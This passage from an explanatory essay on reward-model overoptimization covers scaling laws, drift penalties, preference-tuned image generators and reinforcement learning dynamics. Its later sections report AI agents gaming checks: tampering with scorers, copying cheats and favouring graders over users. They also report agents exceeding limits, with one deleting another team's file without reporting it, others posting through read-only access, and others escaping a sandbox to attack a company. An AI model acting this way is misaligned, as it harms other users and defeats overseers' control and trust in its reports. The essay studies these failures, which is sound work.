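d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a describes how fast quality improves at first and b how strongly the reward model's errors eventually pull it down.

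By the first formula, quality peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The KL divergence of best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N, so if quality peaked at 100 answers, it would take about five million to lose the whole gain. The researchers chose the first formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the curve up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and those trained on more comparisons held up better under optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models did little better than guessing. A language model with 6 billion parameters improved less than one with 1.2 billion, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between learned and gold reward was almost the same. This is mildly good news about larger language models, though only two sizes were compared. Neither model was capable enough to manipulate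 the reward model on purpose, and the researchers warn that their curves may not hold for systems that are.

The OpenAI researchers attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. If longer answers are always better in the training comparisons, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and the language model will then ramble. The researchers had seen this happen in related experiments.

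Because the gold model is a network rather than a person, the experiment measures only how far a small network departs from a large one. It can't detect mistakes that human raters would make too. The researchers mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball without actually grasping it. That is the same kind of failure as the guarded diamond, and it would add to the failure they measured.

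### How much optimization the data can support

Some later methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. They raise the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), models trained this way also over-optimize. The formula for reinforcement learning accurately described how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers at each distance from the original model. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the problem and may have made it worse.

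Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a larger version of the 2022 experiment to find out how much optimization a given amount of data can support. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters. Reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons, then chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. In a simplified mathematical setting, they also proved that the improvement in true quality can't exceed

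σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of quality among answers, K the allowed KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, and p the chance that any given answer is relevant to a new prompt.

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. More optimization can help while K is smaller. Once K passes the other term, the data offers no further gain, and more optimization risks exploiting the reward model's errors. For best-of-N, K is roughly log N − 1, so the two terms grow together if N grows in proportion to M. Twice as many comparisons can therefore support choosing among about twice as many answers.

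If every comparison is relevant to every prompt, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit by only 37%. In the experiments, the best quality reached grew about as slowly as the theory predicts, even after random noise reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model, a logarithm fitted the results about as well as the square root of a logarithm. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted finished answers instead of training a language model, so their law remains untested in full reinforcement learning.

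### The penalty for drifting from the original model

Developers often charge a model for moving away from its original behavior. The training score for an output x becomes

s(x) − β log(π(x)/p(x)),

where p(x) is the probability that the original model produces x and π(x) the probability that the trained model does. An answer that has become 100 times as likely loses 4.6β. Averaged over outputs, the charge is β times the KL divergence, and training that fully succeeded would end at the weighted distribution that lies between sampling and maximizing.

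This prevents a bad outcome only if β is large enough. In the earlier example, one image in a million scores 10 and is worthless. Turning that rare error into a certainty raises the score by about 9.5 and incurs a penalty of 13.8β, so the penalty keeps errors in the minority only if β is above roughly 0.7. A developer who hasn't yet seen the error has no way to know this threshold.

In the 2022 experiment, the penalty worked like stopping training early. A penalized model reached a higher learned reward than an unpenalized model that had drifted equally far, but its gold reward was no better. The researchers cautioned that this might depend on their settings, and they ran most of their reinforcement learning without the penalty.

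Aouad and colleagues describe a fixed limit on drift as the consensus recipe for optimizing a learned reward. But DAPO, a recipe for training models to reason that ByteDance and Tsinghua University published in 2025, drops the penalty on drift, because a model that learns to reason at length has to move far from where it started. This is less risky than it would be with a learned reward, because DAPO checks final answers to math problems against known solutions, which leaves far fewer errors for a drifting model to exploit.

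Developers can also keep updating the score, as in GAN training. If they collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model k times during training, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of b·d·log k, or about 1.4bd for four rounds. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* derives this from simplifying assumptions and doesn't test it.

### Image generators tuned on people's preferences

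Image generators get similar training. People choose between pictures, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the generator to make pictures that the reward model scores highly. Users of these generators often complain that the portraits have glossy skin and that different people's faces look too alike.

Even a reward model with no errors could cause both problems. Suppose that 20% of the original generator's portraits have very smooth skin and that 60% of people prefer the smoother of two portraits. In the standard model of such choices, smooth skin then earns log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, more reward. With a drift penalty of β = 1, the share of smooth portraits rises from 20% to 27%. At β = 0.1 it reaches 94%, and with no penalty the highest-scoring policy is to smooth every face. The 40% of people who prefer natural skin then see it in few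 portraits or none. Comparing two pictures at a time also gives people no way to express a wish for variety, because variety is a property of a set of pictures.

This differs from the failure Soares had in mind. Each picture looks human, and most people prefer it to the alternative. But training has damaged the distribution of faces, and someone who looks at one face at a time may not notice.

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested whether tuned generators can still make an unattractive picture when a user wants one. They took 300 captions of everyday photographs and used a language model to add instructions for qualities people usually rate as bad, such as poor lighting or blurred detail. They then used a second network, trained on human ratings, to check whether the requested flaws appeared. Models tuned for aesthetics often returned conventionally beautiful pictures anyway.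 The researchers compared three of these models with their untuned or less tuned versions and found that DanceFlux had changed the most. Its training had rewarded both general attractiveness and a high CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its description.

The reward models had the same bias. One description specified a dimly lit street with a barely visible red bus. HPSv3, a recent reward model for images, gave a score of 11.9 to a picture that matched the description and 14.6 to a more conventional picture made without those instructions. It gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.2, while polished AI images can reach 10 to 15.

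The experiment used everyday scenes, so it didn't measure glossy skin or how much faces resemble each other. Guo and colleagues cite research that found generated images favor Western features and leave out people who don't fit dominant standards of beauty. But a generator could pick up that bias from imitating its training pictures alone, so the bias isn't clear evidence of over-tuning.

Most remedies change the score. Some developers reward a generator for following complicated descriptions instead of for producing attractive images. Flux Krea is tuned to one team's taste rather than an average of everyone's, partly to avoid what its makers call "the AI feel". Other researchers have proposed a small add-on network for each user, which at least stops one group's preferences from overriding another's. A user who asks for a gloomy picture would still need a score that gives the request priority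 over their usual taste.

Tuned image generators thus look like samplers that training has pushed part of the way toward a maximum. They tend to produce polished, conventional pictures, nothing like the static that scored as a lion. One reason is that training starts from a generator that already makes good pictures, and developers can stop when they see the pictures go wrong.

### How often agents cheat

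An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as fixing a program or booking a trip, and often an automatic check decides whether it succeeded. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the safety company launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents do this on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect.

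| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Four models with openly available weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

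The uncertainty is large for any single model, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. But errors of this kind could not explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table. Some of the most capable models cheat least, and Google's own models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so training for high scores does not inevitably lead to frequent cheating.

A cheating rate gives little information about how an agent came to cheat. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. It might have searched for whatever would free the most space, or it might just as well have picked up a careless habit that training never corrected. In the second case, it was drawing a typical action from a bad distribution.

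In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute measures cheating somewhat differently, counting any action that an evaluation's rules prohibit or that goes outside the permitted scope. A language model reads each agent's reasoning and actions to find such cases. It can miss some, so the institute treats its figures as lower bounds.

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 look more like a search for a high score, because the agents looked for new routes to one and worked through obstacles instead of repeating a familiar trick. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) reports that in June, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's were allowed to read the internet for a task but not write to it. They found a way to post through their read access and left 18,000 messages on an obscure German wiki, asking for answers and trading ways around their restrictions. In July, OpenAI agents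 taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

### Copying a cheat that failed

Agents can also cheat because other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. With an empty record and instructions that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of the agents cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

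When Vaid changed only the label on the cheat from "accepted" to "rejected", most agents still copied it. This looks like sampling, because an agent that only maximized its score would have a reason to avoid a cheat that had just failed. A model trained to continue text produces what is likely to come next, and after one cheat in the record, another is likely. The score did matter somewhat, because more agents, nearly all of them, copied the cheat when it was labeled "accepted".

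The habit also carried over to new problems. With an empty record, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This bad behavior arises through imitation, so anyone worried only about powerful maximizers would miss it.

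### When the grader and the developer disagree

A model that optimizes for its grader's approval and one that optimizes for its developers' goals behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. They differ like Turner's evaluation-child and value-child, who both start out by studying. To tell the two kinds of model apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed models' beliefs about their graders (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026).

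The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task. If beliefs about the grader don't affect a model's behavior, they won't make the copies choose differently. The researchers didn't state the grader's preference in the instructions, because a capable model might suspect a test or not believe the statement.

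They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run. The run trained o3 for capability and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

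The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A late version kept its promise nearly every time if it thought the grader wanted this, but much less often otherwise. A similar trend appeared on 14 coding evaluations, where the two authorities disagreed about harmless matters such as whether to use double quotes. On average, later versions followed the grader over users or developers more often, though the strength of the trend varied. Behavior changed relatively little over the run when the disagreement didn't involve a grader.

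In a separate test, Højmark and colleagues compared OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to cheat on tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted the original model's behavior by 33 percentage points on average and the cheating version's by 86. Training a model in one kind of cheating may therefore make it more sensitive to graders in general.

This is the closest that behavior measured in controlled experiments has come so far to pursuing a learned score as Soares imagined. Still, each model chose between two ordinary actions and had no opportunity to search for the equivalent of blackboard scribbles rated ten million. The models also had no safety training, so the results don't show how a released product behaves.

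They do bear on the dispute between Turner and Shah. Turner had argued that an agent trained with rewards need not care about rewards, and the early version of o3 largely fits his description. As training continued, the model aimed more at the score. More varied training may not prevent this, because a model that correctly guesses what each grader rewards gets full marks on every task. A low cheating rate doesn't rule it out either, since some models recognize tests of this kind. Højmark and colleagues quote one that chose the users' preference, reasoning that graders would reward that choice.

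### Which habits spread in training

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does at least occasionally. A common version, GRPO, has the model answer the same prompt several times and computes each answer's advantage, which is how many standard deviations its score lies above the group's average. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics to predict what happens next. If a behavior appears in a fraction π of answers and has a mean advantage A, its weight (on a logarithmic scale) grows with each batch by

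c · π · A,

where c is a constant for the training recipe.

Rare behavior therefore grows slowly at first. A cheat that appears in 0.1% of answers with an advantage of 2 gains 0.002c per batch, while an honest habit that appears in half of all answers with an advantage of 0.2 gains 0.1c, fifty times as much. A maximizer would choose the cheat as soon as it found it. Dividing by the standard deviation also limits the benefit of an extreme score. In a group of 64 answers, no advantage can exceed about 7.9, however high the best answer scores. Quantilizers are safer than weighting by score because they similarly limit the effect of extreme scores.

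The protection doesn't last, because each batch changes the model that produces the next one. A rare cheat that keeps scoring highly becomes common, and then it spreads quickly. Training can therefore lead to behavior that the original model would almost never have sampled. The process looks more like breeding animals for a trait, with each generation only slightly different from the last, than like sampling or searching for the maximum.

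The same approach predicted how much the reward would rise. With the constant fitted on a single run, its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. It could also predict how changes to the reward would suppress misbehavior, which would help developers fix a bad incentive before spending money on a long run.

Varied training may give reward-seeking an advantage. In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, a mathematical framework for how traits spread. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, training on more varied tasks favors strategies that work across many of them, such as working out what the grader rewards. *Physics of RL* reaches the same conclusion in a toy model, where enough variety in the tasks lets reward-seeking dominate by the end even if it starts out very rare.

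For example, suppose a habit's weight grows by 1% each time the habit proves useful, and training lasts 1,000 steps split evenly among 100 kinds of task. A trick that works on one kind of task is useful ten times and grows by about 10%. A habit of asking what the grader will reward is useful all 1,000 times and grows about 21,000-fold. It could start out a thousand times rarer than the trick and end up about nineteen times as common. With only one kind of task, both would grow equally and the trick would stay a thousand times more common. The example ignores that rare behavior starts growing slowly, so the habit would take longer to overtake the trick.

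Caring about what people actually want also helps on every kind of task, as long as the scores are right. Training on a variety of tasks therefore doesn't by itself favor pleasing graders over serving people. Only tasks where the two require different behavior can favor one over the other, and on those tasks a flawed grader gives higher scores for pleasing graders.

### Proofs and exact checkers

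Jenner and Treutlein thought reaching superhuman performance would require optimizing against a score, since there are no superhuman examples to imitate. In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that people had failed to prove for years. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. A system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an Anthropic model that is not public, proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. These models began by imitating human writing, and their proofs went beyond anything humans had written.

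It is harder to say how much of this was sampling. The Quantum Insider reported in November 2026 that Physical Superintelligence's system found its proof on the third day of a run, so the proof was probably not a single typical sample. Both proofs have versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. But OpenAI says its models found the local smoothing proof on October 18 and the Lean version followed a day later, so Lean confirmed that proof rather than guiding the search for it. The dates don't show how the models were trained, and during training a model may have tried many problems with answers that a computer could check.

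In principle, sampling and an exact checker are enough to get a superhuman answer. Suppose a model writes a correct proof of some open problem once in 10,000 attempts. Its typical attempt fails, but 50,000 attempts have a 99.3% chance of including a correct proof, which the checker will identify. Reinforcement learning can then make such successes more common. *Beam Model Technical Report* finds that the reward levels off at about the share of tasks that the original model can solve at least once in many tries. On this account, training mostly makes rare successes reliable, and the original model could already produce the superhuman answer.

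Jenner and Treutlein were probably right that typical human-like outputs aren't enough, and that something has to select among them. They also expected this selection to produce something like the grotesque faces, but in mathematics it hasn't. If a checker accepts every correct proof and no incorrect ones, the learned score matches the true value everywhere, so the error ε is zero and a search of any length does no harm.

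A learned judge, by contrast, might accept every correct proof but also one in a million wrong ones. If the model is right once in 10,000 attempts, about 99% of the accepted proofs are correct. On a much harder problem, where the model is right once in 100 million attempts, only about 1% are. The judge's error rate is the same in both cases, but it fails on the problems where people most need help.

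Even an exact checker only checks what someone has written down. A program's tests are also exact, but the agents in Vaid's experiments cheated by passing the visible tests without doing the work. In mathematics, a theorem's statement is usually far shorter than its proof, so experts can read the statement, agree that it expresses the question they care about, and have the computer check a proof of any length. Human values have no such statement, so a score learned from examples would have to take Lean's place, and it would be least reliable for plans unlike any that people have judged before.
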